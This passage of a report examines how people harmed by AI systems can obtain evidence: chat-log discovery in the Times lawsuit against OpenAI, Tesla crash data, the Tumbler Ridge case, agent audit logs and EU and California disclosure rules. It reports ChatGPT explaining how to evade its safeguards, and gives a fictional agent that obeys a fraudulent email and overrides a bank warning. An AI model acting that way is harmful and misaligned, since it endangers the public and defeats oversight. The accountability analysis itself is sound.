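Almost everyone in the sample of 20 million conversations has nothing to do with the lawsuit. Removing names doesn't always make a conversation anonymous, because people tell chatbots about their illnesses, marriages and jobs in enough detail for an acquaintance to recognise them. OpenAI (2025) argued that disclosure on this scale was out of proportion to the needs of the case. The News Plaintiffs (2025) replied that privacy was "simply a pretext" for withholding evidence.

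Stein sided with the publishers. OpenAI had relied on a wiretap case, but he held that users have a weaker privacy interest in conversations they voluntarily give to a company that keeps them in the normal course of business. He also found no authority requiring a court to choose the least burdensome form of discovery. His point about voluntary disclosure is less convincing, because someone who asks ChatGPT about a rash has chosen to tell OpenAI, not a newspaper's lawyers. The better justification is that the lawyers see the conversations under tight restrictions, without names, and can't publish them.

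Whether the publishers need so many conversations depends on what they are trying to prove. Suppose that ChatGPT reproduces a publisher's article in one conversation out of every 100,000. A random sample of 100,000 would contain one example on average, and about 37% of such samples would contain none. A sample of 20 million would contain about 200, enough to estimate the rate with a typical error of 7%. A sample of 120 million would reduce the error to about 3% but expose six times as many conversations. The 20 million sample was a reasonable compromise if the aim is to measure how often copying happens. But if the publishers have to show that particular articles among the 10.8 million works were copied, even 120 million conversations might miss most of the copying.

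These calculations assume a random sample, so the deletions matter. If the million or so deleted conversations, about 5% of the sample, had contained copying at five times the normal rate, replacing them with ordinary ones would make the estimate about a sixth too low. Nobody can now check how much copying they contained. People may delete chats to hide an attempt to get around a paywall, or for unrelated reasons, such as keeping a question about a divorce private.

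OpenAI proposed instead to search the sample and hand over only the relevant conversations. This would have exposed far fewer people, and OpenAI could have reported the total number of conversations so the publishers could still calculate a rate. But the publishers would have had to trust OpenAI to design the search, and OpenAI was also telling the court that it lacked good search tools. An independent expert could have run searches approved by both sides, which might have protected users better than mass redaction did.

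The preservation order probably intruded on more people than the sample did. It covered an unlimited number of conversations that users had deleted, overriding a choice OpenAI had given them. An order limited to conversations that mention the publishers' work would have intruded much less, but in January 2025 OpenAI told the court that it had no existing way to preserve only those. If the publishers are right about Project Giraffe, a narrower order may have been possible, and OpenAI's statements may have contributed to the broad order it then fought in its users' name.

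### What a lawsuit costs

By July 2026 the Times had spent more than $28 million on lawsuits against AI companies, according to an Associated Press story in AsiaOne's *News outlets urge a judge to sanction OpenAI* (2026). The New York Times Company (2026) reported costs of $4.2 million for the first quarter of 2026, or about $47,000 a day. The $365,000 that iTutorGroup paid to settle a case about more than 200 rejected applicants would have covered roughly eight days of those costs. Erin Kistler can claim at most $1,000 for each violation of the Fair Credit Reporting Act, plus punitive damages.

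Discovery can cost less than the Times's bill, which covers several years, more than one opponent and much work beyond collecting evidence. Mobley got his list of Workday's customers without a newspaper's budget. But a rejected applicant cannot sensibly pay for experts to examine a scoring model over one lost job, so she needs thousands of fellow claimants, a lawyer who will work for a share of the winnings, or an agency or charity to bring the case for her. Harms that are small for each person and hard to see are the least likely to attract such help.

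Discovery is also expensive for defendants. OpenAI says it has spent "hundreds of hours and millions of dollars" on discovery in the publishers' case. A company facing such costs may settle a weak claim just to avoid them, which is the main argument for requiring plaintiffs to show a plausible claim before discovery begins. That rule protects companies from speculative lawsuits, but it also stops people whose suspicions are correct when all their evidence is on the company's servers.

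### Tesla's missing crash data

*Benavides v. Tesla* (2025) shows what can happen when a plaintiff has another way to get the record. In April 2019, a Tesla Model S using Autopilot, its driver-assistance system, drove through a junction in Key Largo, Florida, while its driver reached for a dropped phone. The car hit a parked car, killing Naibel Benavides Leon, 22, and badly injuring her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo.

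Angulo and her family wanted the data the car had recorded just before the crash. Tesla said it did not have the data. An expert for the plaintiffs recovered it from the car's own computer and found that the car had sent a copy to Tesla within minutes of the collision. The plaintiffs used the recording to reconstruct what the car had detected. Tesla said it had handled the matter clumsily but had not hidden anything.

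In August 2025 a jury in Miami put the total harm at $129 million and held Tesla responsible for a third of it and the driver for the rest. Punitive damages of $200 million brought Tesla's total to about $243 million. The jury heard much other evidence, including the driver's admission that he had not been watching the road, so the data alone can't explain the verdict. But without the data, the plaintiffs would have had to rely mainly on Tesla's account of what the software detected.

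They could contradict Tesla because the computer had survived and someone outside the company could examine it. Most people harmed by an AI system have no such device to examine. Eightfold's scores are on its own or its customers' systems, and an applicant who is told that no record exists can only ask a judge to order another search. ChatGPT users are slightly better off because they can save their own conversations, but that doesn't help someone harmed by another person's use of ChatGPT.

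### Tumbler Ridge: from the parties to the public

On 10 February 2026, 18-year-old Jesse Van Rootselaar killed eight people in the town of Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. She shot her mother and younger brother at home, then five students and an educational assistant at the secondary school, and then herself. OpenAI has said that it banned her ChatGPT account in June 2025 and that she opened another. It did not alert the police about the banned account, and Altman later apologised to the town for not doing so.

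Survivors, victims' families and the provincial government are suing OpenAI for negligence in California, which lets the Canadian plaintiffs use US discovery. They need the chat logs to learn what the banned user told ChatGPT and how it replied. They also need internal messages and testimony to learn which employees read the conversations before the ban and why nobody called the police, because the logs don't record either.

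The public learned about the conversations from the press before learning anything from the court. *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations* (The Canadian Press, 2026) summarises two articles that Mother Jones, a US magazine, published in the autumn of 2026. According to the first, ChatGPT told Van Rootselaar how to get around its safeguards by presenting mass shootings as fictional or hypothetical. The second, which relied on unnamed sources, reported that ChatGPT had called an ammunition device she had 3D-printed "super cute" and later advised her on making it work better.

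By then the logs were also in the court file, under a request to keep them sealed. In US law, evidence that the parties only exchange with each other is usually private, and a protective order can forbid recipients to publish it. Documents filed with a court are open to the public unless someone gives the judge a good reason to seal them. In the Tumbler Ridge cases, OpenAI had to show specific, compelling reasons that outweighed public access.

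On 3 December Judge Jacqueline Scott Corley ruled that it had not. She rejected its arguments in turn:

- **The police investigation.** Neither the Royal Canadian Mounted Police nor the province had asked her to seal the logs, and the province opposed it.
- **Privacy law in British Columbia.** OpenAI had made only a "vague reference" to it, and nobody in the province had claimed a privacy interest in the month or more since the motions were filed.
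- **The Stored Communications Act.** This US statute restricts the disclosure of users' electronic communications, but OpenAI had not shown that it applies to ChatGPT.

Corley also thought a blanket seal was particularly inappropriate when so much had already appeared in the press. The plaintiffs had asked for some redactions of their own. She allowed those covering conversations about making explosives and other weapons, but not those covering possible sexual content involving a minor, because ChatGPT's replies to someone who said she was a minor are central to the case. She ordered the rest released on 8 December.

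Corley's ruling on the Stored Communications Act may matter most to future claimants. If the act did cover chatbots, providers would have strong grounds for refusing to give civil litigants the content of other people's conversations. She decided only that OpenAI had failed to make its case, so another company could try a better argument.

The privacy interests here were also much weaker than in the Times's case. The conversations belonged to one dead person and were the central evidence, while the publishers wanted conversations from people who had done nothing and did not know that anyone might read them. One person's logs are generally enough to prove a claim about one event, but showing how a system usually behaves requires many people's. Corley's decision therefore gives little support to anyone who wants to publish the Times's sample.

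OpenAI has also resisted disclosure to a regulator. British Columbia's privacy commissioner ordered the company to produce documents for an investigation into the shooting, and in October OpenAI asked the province's Supreme Court to review the order, according to The Canadian Press' *OpenAI challenging B.C. privacy order for details of Tumbler Ridge shooting* (2026). A regulator can demand evidence without first suing anyone, but it may still have to defend the demand in court.

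### What later claimants don't see

The Times and its lawyers now know far more about OpenAI's logs than anyone who might sue next. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) notes that the public version of Monaco's second deposition is largely blacked out. In the publishers' motion, black bars cover the share of all ChatGPT conversations that OpenAI deleted and most of what its searches for news content involved. A novelist or a small newspaper reading the motion learns that Project Giraffe existed and can ask for it by name, but would still have to sue, survive a motion to dismiss and fight for much of the same material.

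A settlement can hide even more. In April 2024, just before a trial, Tesla settled with the family of Walter Huang, an Apple engineer who had died when his Model X hit a motorway barrier with Autopilot on. The amount was confidential, and no jury decided whether the system was at fault. Protective orders often require lawyers to return or destroy the other side's documents when a case ends, so another family's lawyers may not be able to use what the first lawyers found. *Benavides* went to trial instead, and the evidence about the uploaded crash data came out in open court, so lawyers in later Autopilot cases now know to ask Tesla for its copy of the data.

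There are good reasons to allow some secrecy. Companies hand over documents more readily if competitors and journalists won't see them, and a family that needs money for medical care may prefer a quick, confidential payment to years of litigation for the benefit of strangers. Judges can partly reconcile secrecy with the needs of other claimants by letting plaintiffs' lawyers share documents, under the same restrictions, with others who have similar claims, so that each doesn't have to start again.

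Some states go further. Florida law bars courts from issuing orders that conceal a public hazard, meaning something that has caused injury and is likely to do so again. A car that drives through junctions fits that description much more easily than software that marks down older applicants.

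## Which records must a system keep for its conduct to be reconstructed?

An investigator reconstructing what an AI system did needs a log showing which version ran, what instructions and inputs it received, what it produced and did, who approved it, when each step happened and who was responsible. If nobody recorded these facts, a right of access achieves little, because the organisation can truthfully reply that it holds nothing, and a judge can't make it produce a log that its software never wrote. The applicants suing Workday may face this problem.

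AI agents use software tools to carry out multi-step tasks with little supervision. *Governing AI Agents* (2025) points out that developers can design them to write detailed records automatically. A clerk who makes a wrong payment, by contrast, may leave only the payment and an unreliable memory. Because an agent can take dozens of steps in a minute while nobody is watching, someone has to decide before anything goes wrong what it should record.

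### A wrong payment

Suppose that Linden Lettings, a fictional letting agency, uses an AI agent to return tenants' deposits. It owes a former tenant, Nadia Brandt, €1,840. On 3 April the agent sends the money to someone else. Its log reads:

| Time | Type of entry | Content |
|---|---|---|
| 09:02:10 | Start | Refund Agent 3.2, model version 2028-01, started by J. Keller for Linden Lettings |
| 09:02:11 | Instructions | Return deposits for tenancies that ended in March. A person must approve any refund over €1,000 |
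| 09:02:41 | Input | Tenancy record: N. Brandt, €1,840, account ending 4471 |
| 09:03:05 | Input | Email signed "N. Brandt", asking for payment to a new account ending 9026 |
| 09:03:22 | Output | Proposal shown to Keller: refund €1,840 to N. Brandt |
| 09:05:48 | Approval | Keller clicks "Approve" |
| 09:05:50 | Tool call | Request to bank: pay €1,840 to N. Brandt, account ending 9026 |
| 09:05:51 | Tool result | Bank warns that the name does not match the account |
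| 09:05:52 | Tool call | Same request, with an instruction to ignore the warning |
| 09:05:53 | Tool result | Bank sends the payment |

A fraudster wrote the email and owns the account ending in 9026. Each field helps to establish how the money got there:

| Field | Question it answers | Effect if it is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Model and software version | Which system acted? | Nobody can rerun the same version, and an update may have removed the fault |
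| Instructions | What had people told it to do? | An investigator can't tell whether the agent broke a rule or nobody had set one |
| Inputs | What information did it have? | The false email disappears, and the payment looks like a random malfunction |
| Outputs | What did it propose? | Nobody knows what Keller saw before she approved |
| Approvals | Who agreed, and to what? | Linden can say that a person checked the payment, and Brandt can't disprove it |
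| Tool calls and results | What did it do? | The bank's warning disappears |
| Timestamps | In what order did things happen? | Nobody can tell that the approval came before the warning |
| Responsible party | Who answers for the agent? | Brandt may not know whom to claim against |

With only the bank's record of the payment, Brandt could show that the money went to the wrong account, and Linden could reply that a member of staff had approved it. The full log makes that defence much weaker, because it shows that Keller approved a name and an amount without seeing the account number. The warning arrived three seconds later, and the agent overrode it without asking her again.

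The record of the failed first attempt is as important as the record of the payment. *Auditable Agents* (2026) warns that an auditor who lacks the context of an action can't tell a compliant run from a retry that bypassed a rule. If Linden's agent logged only completed payments, this one would look compliant.

Nobody at Linden had decided who should deal with a warning that arrived after approval. *EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* argues that logs of inputs, outputs and tool calls are not enough where people and AI systems share important work, because many failures come from unclear roles and weak oversight. It proposes also recording when authority passes between a person and the system, when a person exercises oversight, and who is responsible for the final decision.

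### Identifying the agent

Brandt at least knows that Linden owed her money. Someone who receives a scam call from an agent, or loses a booking to one, may not know who runs it. In *Visibility into AI Agents*, Chan, Ezell and colleagues (2024) proposed that agents carry identifiers as well as keep activity logs. An identifier lets the other party see that an agent is involved, and possibly which one. It can link to an "agent card" that describes the agent's permissions, tools and test results, as well as the people and companies behind it.

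They also proposed real-time monitoring, which lets a company stop an agent while it is misbehaving. Monitoring may prevent some harm, but it doesn't require the company to store anything, so people who are still harmed may have no evidence of what the agent did.

A year later, *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (Chan, Wei and colleagues, 2025) compared tying an agent to a legal person with registering a car. Everyone can see the number plate, but the owner's name can stay in a registry that only authorised people may search. The paper acknowledged that people can strip identifying data from an agent's outputs, and that an identifier is useful only if others recognise it. A fraudster has an incentive to run an agent without one, so banks and websites would probably have to refuse unidentified agents for identifiers to do much against deliberate misuse.

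Later proposals specify the contents in more detail. *A Novel Zero-Trust Identity Framework for Agentic AI* (2025) would include the creator, deployer and owner, the dates of creation and last update, and a code calculated from the model's parameters that would reveal any change to the model. *AICID* (2026) describes an early prototype for AI systems that contribute to scientific papers. Each system has a public profile that lists its base model, its version and a linked human operator.

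Identification becomes harder when one agent passes work to another. Chan and colleagues noted in 2024 that no method existed for determining when an agent had created a sub-agent. Darapaneni, Padmaja K and Gnana Chaithra D (2026), in *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, propose a log entry for every handoff between agents. But *AI Identity* (2026), a review of the field, found that no technical standard covers delegation from beginning to end. If Linden's agent had hired a second company's agent to make the payment, Brandt might find two logs but no reliable way to connect them.

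### Who writes the log

Brandt has to rely on a log written by the software she is complaining about. Zhao (2026), in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, uses a constructed case to show why an investigator should compare such a log with records from other sources. A firm says that a person approves every external email its agent sends. Its written policy for emails with attachments is more precise: a person must first approve a permission that names the recipient and the attachment. The agent, the server that issues permissions and the mail gateway keep separate logs. An auditor checks three emails:

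- **All the logs agree.** The server recorded a person's approval, and the gateway then delivered the same attachment to the same recipient. This email met the policy.
- **The permission is missing.** The agent's log says that the user clicked to confirm in a chat window, but the server has no permission for the email. If the server's log is complete, the firm's claim is false.
- **Part of the server's log is missing.** The agent's log mentions no permission, and the firm lost the server's records for that hour while moving its storage. The auditor can't decide either way.

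The firm can support a claim about every email only by accounting for all of them, but people like Brandt need to prove only one breach to contradict it. But to prove that something, such as an approval, did not happen, they need a log that is complete for the relevant period.

By the standard in Zhao's example, Keller's click did not authorise the payment because it did not cover the account number. Zhao finds current technical drafts weak on this point. One draft from the Internet Engineering Task Force, which develops internet standards, lists seven minimum fields for an agent's audit record, including the action requested but not details such as its recipient. Linden could meet this minimum with a log that recorded the agent's payment request but not the account. Guidance from OWASP, a software security organisation, does include those details, but neither document creates a legal duty.

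### Making changes visible

A company might also alter its log after a complaint. To reveal this, *aiAuthZ* (2026), a proposed system for controlling what agents may do, links the rows of a log by hashes. A hash is a short code calculated from data, and in practice any change to the data produces a different code. Each row's hash depends on the one before:

*hash of row n = SHA-256(hash of row n − 1, n, contents of row n)*

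SHA-256 is a standard way to calculate hashes. If someone at Linden deleted the row with the bank's warning, the row numbers would have a gap, and the next row would refer to a hash that no longer existed.

An administrator with control of the whole log could still delete the warning, renumber the later rows and recalculate all their hashes. *aiAuthZ* therefore lets the operator copy the latest hash to external storage that doesn't allow changes. A rewritten log would not match the copy. This protects only rows written before the last copy, so it works best with frequent copies. *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (2026) proposes storing such hashes on a blockchain, a shared ledger that no single company controls, while keeping the sensitive documents private. It notes that without such an outside check, people have to trust an operator that runs its own audit log.

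Hashes show whether someone has changed an entry, but they can't show that the entry was true or that the agent recorded everything. If Linden's agent had never logged the warning, every hash would still match, and only the bank's own records would reveal the omission.

### What the EU AI Act requires

The EU AI Act will require high-risk systems to be technically able to log events automatically throughout their lifetime, under the European Commission's *Article 12*. The requirement probably would not cover Linden's agent, because returning deposits is not on the Act's list of high-risk uses.

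The article gives a minimum list of contents only for remote biometric identification, such as facial recognition in public places. Those systems must be able to record when each use began and ended, which database they searched, the input that led to a match, and who verified the result. For other high-risk systems, the log must cover events relevant to identifying risks and major changes, to the provider's monitoring after sale, and to the deployer's monitoring during use.

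These purposes do not include helping an affected person challenge a decision. A hiring software company might argue that it need only keep error reports and overall statistics, not each applicant's score. A regulator could answer that nobody can detect discrimination without individual scores, but the text does not settle the point.

Article 19, reproduced on the law firm Mishcon de Reya's *Article 19* page, requires providers to keep automatically generated logs, and Article 26(6), in the European Commission's *Article 26*, requires the same of deployers. Both must keep the logs for a period appropriate to the system's purpose and for at least six months, unless other law provides otherwise. The duty covers only logs "under their control".

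Most people cannot use any remedy because they do not know that a system is being used on them. Article 26(11) addresses this. Deployers that use a listed high-risk system to make, or help make, decisions about people must tell those people. But the article does not specify when they must do so, or require them to name the provider or report the result. An employer might try to comply by adding a sentence to its privacy policy.

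### The delayed timetable

None of these duties applies yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but the AI omnibus, an amending law published on EUR-Lex, postponed them in July 2026. The law's stated reasons for the delay are that technical standards were late and that some member states had not set up their authorities in time. The proposal to narrow access requests is part of a separate omnibus.

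| Systems | Duties apply from |
|---|---|
| Listed uses, such as hiring, credit scoring and education | 2 December 2027 |
| AI in products that already need safety checks, such as medical devices | 2 August 2028 |
| Older high-risk systems intended for public authorities | 2 August 2030 at the latest |
| Other older high-risk systems | Only after a significant change in design |

The exemption for older systems may matter more than the delay. A company that starts selling a hiring tool in November 2027 can keep selling it without meeting the new requirements, as long as it never significantly changes the tool's design. The exemption covers operators, which include deployers as well as providers, so an employer using the tool in 2030 might not have to keep its logs or tell applicants about it. Most software changes often, which should bring many products under the Act eventually. Companies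 and regulators will probably disagree about whether retraining a model counts as a significant change in design.

### Six months of logs, three years to sue

People can lose evidence long before their right to sue expires. Under the EU's new product liability rules, *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), a claimant has three years to start a case from when she knows, or should know, about the damage, the defect and the company responsible. The right to compensation normally ends ten years after the product went on the market, or 25 years if an injury was slow to appear. The rules apply to products that go on the market after 8 December 2026.

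Suppose a hospital's triage software wrongly gives a patient low priority on 1 March 2029, and she suffers lasting harm. The hospital keeps the log for the six-month minimum and deletes it on 1 September. In March 2030 she reads that the software had a fault. She has until March 2033 to sue, but the hospital deleted the best record of what happened six months before she had any reason to ask for it. Even a patient who knew everything on the first day would have the log available for only the first six of her 36 months to sue.

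A court can't easily make up for this loss, because the directive requires a defendant to disclose only relevant evidence "at the defendant's disposal". The directive's presumptions in favour of claimants may help some of them. The mismatch affects regulators too. The AI Office, the EU body that supervises some AI systems, has five years to fine a company for breaking the AI Act. It can order companies under its supervision to retain data, but it would have to do so before they deleted the logs.

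The six-month retention period is a minimum, and a judge could decide that it was too short to be "appropriate" for software that can injure people. Until a court says so, a cautious claimant should treat six months as the deadline for getting evidence. If she learns about the system in time, she can make an access request under Article 15 of the GDPR and keep the reply. The timing of the notice under Article 26(11) therefore matters, because a patient or applicant who hears about the system a year later may find that the records have been deleted.

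Legislators could instead tie retention to the limitation period for decisions that can cause serious harm. They could also require companies to stop deleting a person's records after a complaint or a known incident. Pausing deletion would cost much less, but it wouldn't help the patient in the example, who did not know she had anything to complain about.

### When several companies hold the pieces

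The words "under their control" in the retention duties leave open who has to keep what. In hiring, the employer is usually the deployer and the software company the provider. The software company may hold the scores and the model version, while the employer's own system shows which applications a recruiter opened. Neither log alone shows whether the score led to the rejection, so an applicant needs both, and a common reference number to match them.

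Chan and colleagues explain why different parties hold different records. A company that runs an agent can see all its inputs and outputs, but may choose not to store them. The provider of a tool, such as a bank or a booking website, sees only the requests that reach it. Some cloud companies promise business customers not to log what the customers' models receive and produce. Under its 2024 version of this promise, Google still kept logs for 72 hours. If someone downloads a model and runs it on their own computer, there may be no company that holds a log of what it did.

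The AI Act partly deals with this through contracts. Article 25(4), in Eduverse's *Obligations of providers and deployers*, requires a provider to agree in writing with its suppliers on the information and technical access it needs to comply with the Act. A hiring software company could use such an agreement to get records from the developer of the underlying model. But Article 25(4) gives a job applicant no right to see the agreement or the records.

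A model's developer may know little about how the model is used. Newsweek reported in November 2026 that Maven, a military system made by the software company Palantir, had helped strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours during the US-Israeli war on Iran. One strike killed about 120 children at a school in Minab. Maven reportedly ran Claude, a model made by Anthropic. According to The Next Web, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in June 2026 that a human makes the final decision, but that he did not know what role, if any, Claude had played in the Minab strike.

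### Storage and privacy

Storing text logs for longer costs very little, though companies may object to the expense. If the log of one job application takes up 50 kilobytes and storage costs 2 US cents per gigabyte per month, a company could keep a million such logs for three years for about $36. An agent that records its screen might produce 200 megabytes in each run, and storing a million runs for three years would cost about $144,000, or 14 cents per run. Companies would probably spend more on securing the logs, searching them and paying people who can interpret them.

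Privacy is a better objection. Under the data minimisation principle in European data protection law, organisations should not hold more personal data than they need. Chan and colleagues warn that as people delegate more of their lives to agents, the agents' logs could reveal almost as much as surveillance of those people, and governments or companies could abuse the logs. They suggest collecting more detail only where the risk is higher and limiting who can see it. A researcher would get statistics, while an investigator would have to show a compelling need before seeing a named person's records.

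*aiAuthZ* offers a technical compromise in which the operator permanently erases the encrypted contents of a row after a set period but keeps the decision and a hash of the contents. The chain can still be verified because the hashes never depended on the encrypted text. In Brandt's case, Linden could erase the email after a year and still prove that the agent had received something and made a payment. If the email provider had kept a copy, an investigator could check it against the hash, but without a copy nobody could recover what the email said. Hashes of short, predictable data can also leak information, since someone could hash every possible account number until one matched.

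How long a company should keep records also depends on whose privacy they affect. The New York Times's demand for ChatGPT logs exposed millions of users to help publishers prove their claims. A job applicant's log mostly concerns the applicant, who may want the company to keep it. A company could give her a digitally signed copy with its decision and delete its own version sooner. She could then decide how long to keep it, and the signature would reveal any changes she made. But an auditor looking for discrimination would need the records of many applicants, most of whom would not have kept theirs.

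### What happened and why

A complete log can establish what a system did without explaining why. Brandt's log shows that the agent received a false email and then paid the account named in it. It doesn't show why the agent trusted the email over the tenancy record, or why it ignored the bank. Zhao similarly argues that a record of someone's approval can't show what they understood or intended when they gave it.

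Some agents also log their reasoning in words. These logs can provide useful leads, but they may leave out what influenced the model. According to the European Commission's *AI Act* page, it is often impossible to find out why an AI system made a decision or took an action, which makes it hard to tell whether an employer has treated an applicant unfairly.

An investigator can learn more by experiment if the log contains enough to repeat the run. She could give the same version of Linden's agent the same task 100 times with the email and 100 times without it. If it paid the wrong account 90 times with the email and never without it, that would be strong evidence that the email caused the mistake. She could also vary the bank's reply to find out whether the agent usually ignores warnings. These tests need the exact version, instructions and inputs, so a company that deletes them removes the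 best way to answer such questions later.

Brandt may not need the answer to get her €1,840 back. She mainly has to show that Linden owed her the money and sent it to someone else. A rejected applicant who alleges disparate impact has to show that the software disadvantages a group, not what went on inside the model. The reasons matter more to the provider, which has to correct the fault, and to a court that must decide whether the provider or the deployer should pay.

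## What do model documentation and training-data disclosures tell outsiders?

Outsiders can use model documentation and training-data disclosures to learn how a developer tested a model, what weaknesses it found and roughly where the training data came from. These documents rarely show whether the developer used a particular book or photograph, and almost never show what the model did to a particular person. But anyone can read a published document without going to court, so it is often the first evidence a claimant or auditor has.

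### From model cards to system cards

In *Model Cards for Model Reporting* (2018), Margaret Mitchell and colleagues proposed the model card, a standard document that developers would release with each trained model so that people could compare models on fairness as well as accuracy. *"Model Cards for Model Reporting" in 2024* (2024) lists the card's nine sections: model details, intended use, the factors considered in testing, metrics, evaluation data, training data, quantitative analyses of the results, ethical considerations, and caveats and recommendations.

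The factors section of a model card lists characteristics, such as a person's age, that may affect how well the model works, and the quantitative analyses section gives results for each group. If a card for Workday's hiring model had shown separate error rates for applicants over and under 40, Derek Mobley's lawyers could have quoted them in his first complaint against the company, before any discovery. According to *Aspirations and Practice of Model Documentation* (2022), the model details section also names the people responsible for the model and explains how to contact them. Even so, model cards may suit engineers and regulators better than the people a model affects.

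Frontier developers now publish system cards, which are much longer than model cards and also cover the safeguards around a model. The June 2026 card for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 has 319 pages, as Willison (2026) notes in *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know*. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, goes through the card for the versions released that November. That card covers the model's ability to help with biological weapons, cyberattacks and AI research, its resistance to misuse, its behaviour as an agent, its honesty, and its welfare.

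The original proposal gave training data one of its nine sections, but these cards give it little space. In Anthropic's July 2026 card for Claude Opus 5, the sections on training data, crowd workers and usage policy all start on page 10. The June card, *Claude Fable 5*, describes a "proprietary mix" of data and a web crawler that follows robots.txt, a file website owners use to tell crawlers what to avoid. Mowshowitz found no meaningful change to the training summary in November. *Behold Mythos!*, a newsletter article on the June release, lists the training data among the things Anthropic did not disclose.

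### One card, three readers

A claimant, an auditor and a regulator would each find something different in the November card:

| Part of the card | Claimant | Auditor | Regulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training summary | Too general to prove the use of one work | Almost nothing to check | A reason to request the full documentation |
| Biological weapons tests | Rarely relevant | Scores and a method to examine | Evidence on whether the safeguards are adequate |
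| Attacks hidden in text that an agent reads | Proof that the developer knew of the danger | A starting point for testing a customer's agent | A weakness to follow up |
| Tests of honesty and of escapes from test environments | Useful if the harm fits the pattern | Behaviour to look for | A reason to ask about real incidents |
| Tests by METR and the UK AI Security Institute | Evidence from someone other than the developer | A check on the developer's results | Experts to question |

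Suppose Linden's refund agent ran on this model. Nadia Brandt could use the card to show that the model's developer knew agents sometimes follow malicious text, though not to prove that the false email had misled this agent. Showing what the developer knew would help a negligence claim, which depends partly on whether a company could have foreseen the harm. The developer could cite the same pages as a warning that Linden had ignored.

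An auditor would want to know what result counts as a pass. In two biology and chemistry exercises, 27 of 32 participants said they could not have finished within 16 hours without Mythos 5.2, yet none of the reports scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. Mowshowitz agrees with Anthropic that the model fell short of the next threshold for biological risk, but complains that the company has not made clear what result would have crossed it. Without knowing that, an auditor could check the measurements but could not tell whether they support Anthropic's conclusion.

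A regulator can learn most by comparing system cards over time. In its *System Card* (2026) for the previous version, published in September, Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned behaviour from "very low" to "low", citing uncertainty after recent incidents in cybersecurity evaluations. Unlike other readers of the card, a regulator could ask for the records of those incidents.

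Companies can also revise a card after release. A later version of Anthropic's June card, for example, includes a changelog. A claimant should save the version that was current when the harm happened, because a later one may describe different safeguards.

### How much do companies disclose?

The Foundation Model Transparency Index scores companies across the industry on disclosure, with one point for each of 100 indicators they satisfy. For *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, Wan, Klyman and colleagues (2025) asked companies for reports, compiled the information themselves for six that did not provide one, and then let companies respond to their scores.

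| Edition | Companies | Indicators | Average score | Highest score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 10 | Original 100 | 37 | 54 |
| 2024 | 14 | Original 100 | 58 | 85 |
| 2025 | 13 | Revised 100 | 41 | 95 |

IBM scored 95 in 2025, while xAI and Midjourney scored 14. Companies disclosed least about their training data, the computing power used in training, how people use their models, and the effects of that use. They published many tests of capabilities and risks but often gave too little detail for anyone to repeat them. No company adequately disclosed how far its training data overlapped with the tests, so outsiders can't tell whether the answers were in a model's training data.

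The fall from 58 to 41 overstates how much companies cut back on disclosure, because Wan and colleagues changed the indicators and the set of companies scored. The three lowest scorers were also all among the six companies that had sent no report. But some companies did become more secretive. Meta's score fell by 29 points and Mistral's by 37, and AI21 Labs stopped disclosing its computing power and energy use, which it had published a year earlier.

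A high score would still be of limited use to someone with a claim. Several data indicators cover only the five largest sources by volume, so a company could earn those points without mentioning a small publisher. No indicator measures whether a person affected by a decision can get a record of it. The closest ones measure whether the developer keeps a public log of changes to the model and whether users can see the text it generates before its answer.

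Documentation of agents is thinner. *The AI Agent Index* (Casper, Bailey and colleagues, 2025) found plenty of public information about what agents could do but little about their safety. A second edition, *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026), examined 30 widely used agents in six areas, including autonomy, evaluation and safety. Results from the developer's own safety tests were available for only five agents, and information about outside testing for only seven.

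These figures matter because an agent can fail even if its underlying model is well documented. In Linden's case, the model's developer might have published hundreds of pages of tests, but none would cover the tool that let the agent override the bank's warning. The company that built the agent would have had to test that tool, and most such companies publish no results.

### What European law requires

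Article 53 of the EU AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models, which can perform many different tasks, to prepare technical documentation. It must cover the model's design, training, testing and energy use, as well as where the data came from and how the provider selected them. The AI Office and national authorities can request this documentation. Companies that build products on the model get a narrower set of documents explaining its capabilities and limits, and the public gets only a summary of the training content.

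Article 53 gives a job applicant no right to the documentation that would help her most. A hiring software company that builds on someone else's model can learn about that model's limits, but the applicant would have to get that information from the company through an access request or a lawsuit.

These duties have applied to new models since 2 August 2025, and the Commission has been able to enforce them since 2 August 2026. Providers of older models have until August 2027 to comply. Providers of most open-source models are exempt from producing the first two sets of documents but must still publish the summary.

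The Act's recitals say the summary should help people, including copyright holders, to enforce their rights. In July 2025 the Commission published a template for it, with three parts:

1. **General information.** The provider identifies itself and the model, and gives the amount of training data in broad bands. For text, the middle band runs from 1 billion to 10 trillion tokens (words or parts of words), so the largest dataset in it could be 10,000 times the size of the smallest.
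2. **Sources.** The provider names large public datasets and describes its web crawling, user data and synthetic data. It lists the top 10% of the internet domains it scraped, measured by the amount of content taken. Smaller companies list the top 5% or 1,000 domains, whichever is fewer. For data licensed from rights holders, the provider has to say only whether it has such licences and for what type of content.
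3. **Processing.** The provider describes how it respected rights holders' opt-outs and removed illegal content.

The list of domains is probably the most useful part for a publisher. A newspaper that finds its website on the list has good evidence that the provider copied something from it, and that evidence often justifies a letter from a lawyer.

### California's AB 2013

California's law requires less detail but covers more systems. AB 2013 requires developers of generative AI available to Californians to publish a "high-level summary" of their training datasets on their websites. The court order excerpted in The Volokh Conspiracy's *California AI Model Training Disclosure Law Likely Doesn't Violate First Amendment* (2026) lists 12 topics for the summary, including the datasets' sources or owners, their size, the dates of collection, and whether they contain copyrighted material, personal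 information or synthetic data.

The law took effect on 1 January 2026 and covers systems released since January 2022, including free ones. According to *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* (Popular AI, 2026), it sets no penalties of its own, but the state could probably enforce it through its Unfair Competition Law.

The summaries published so far are very general. OpenAI groups the data behind all its systems into public material, data from partners, information from users and human trainers, and synthetic data, and says collection began around 2018. xAI also names only broad groups. A developer that answers yes to the question of whether its data includes copyrighted material reveals almost nothing, because nearly any large collection of web pages contains copyrighted text and images.

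### Was my work in the data?

Even a fairly detailed summary may leave a rights holder unable to answer this question. Suppose an illustrator has 60 drawings on a large image-sharing site, and a developer's summary names the site. Suppose also that the developer took one image in 20 from it at random. The chance that it took none of hers is:

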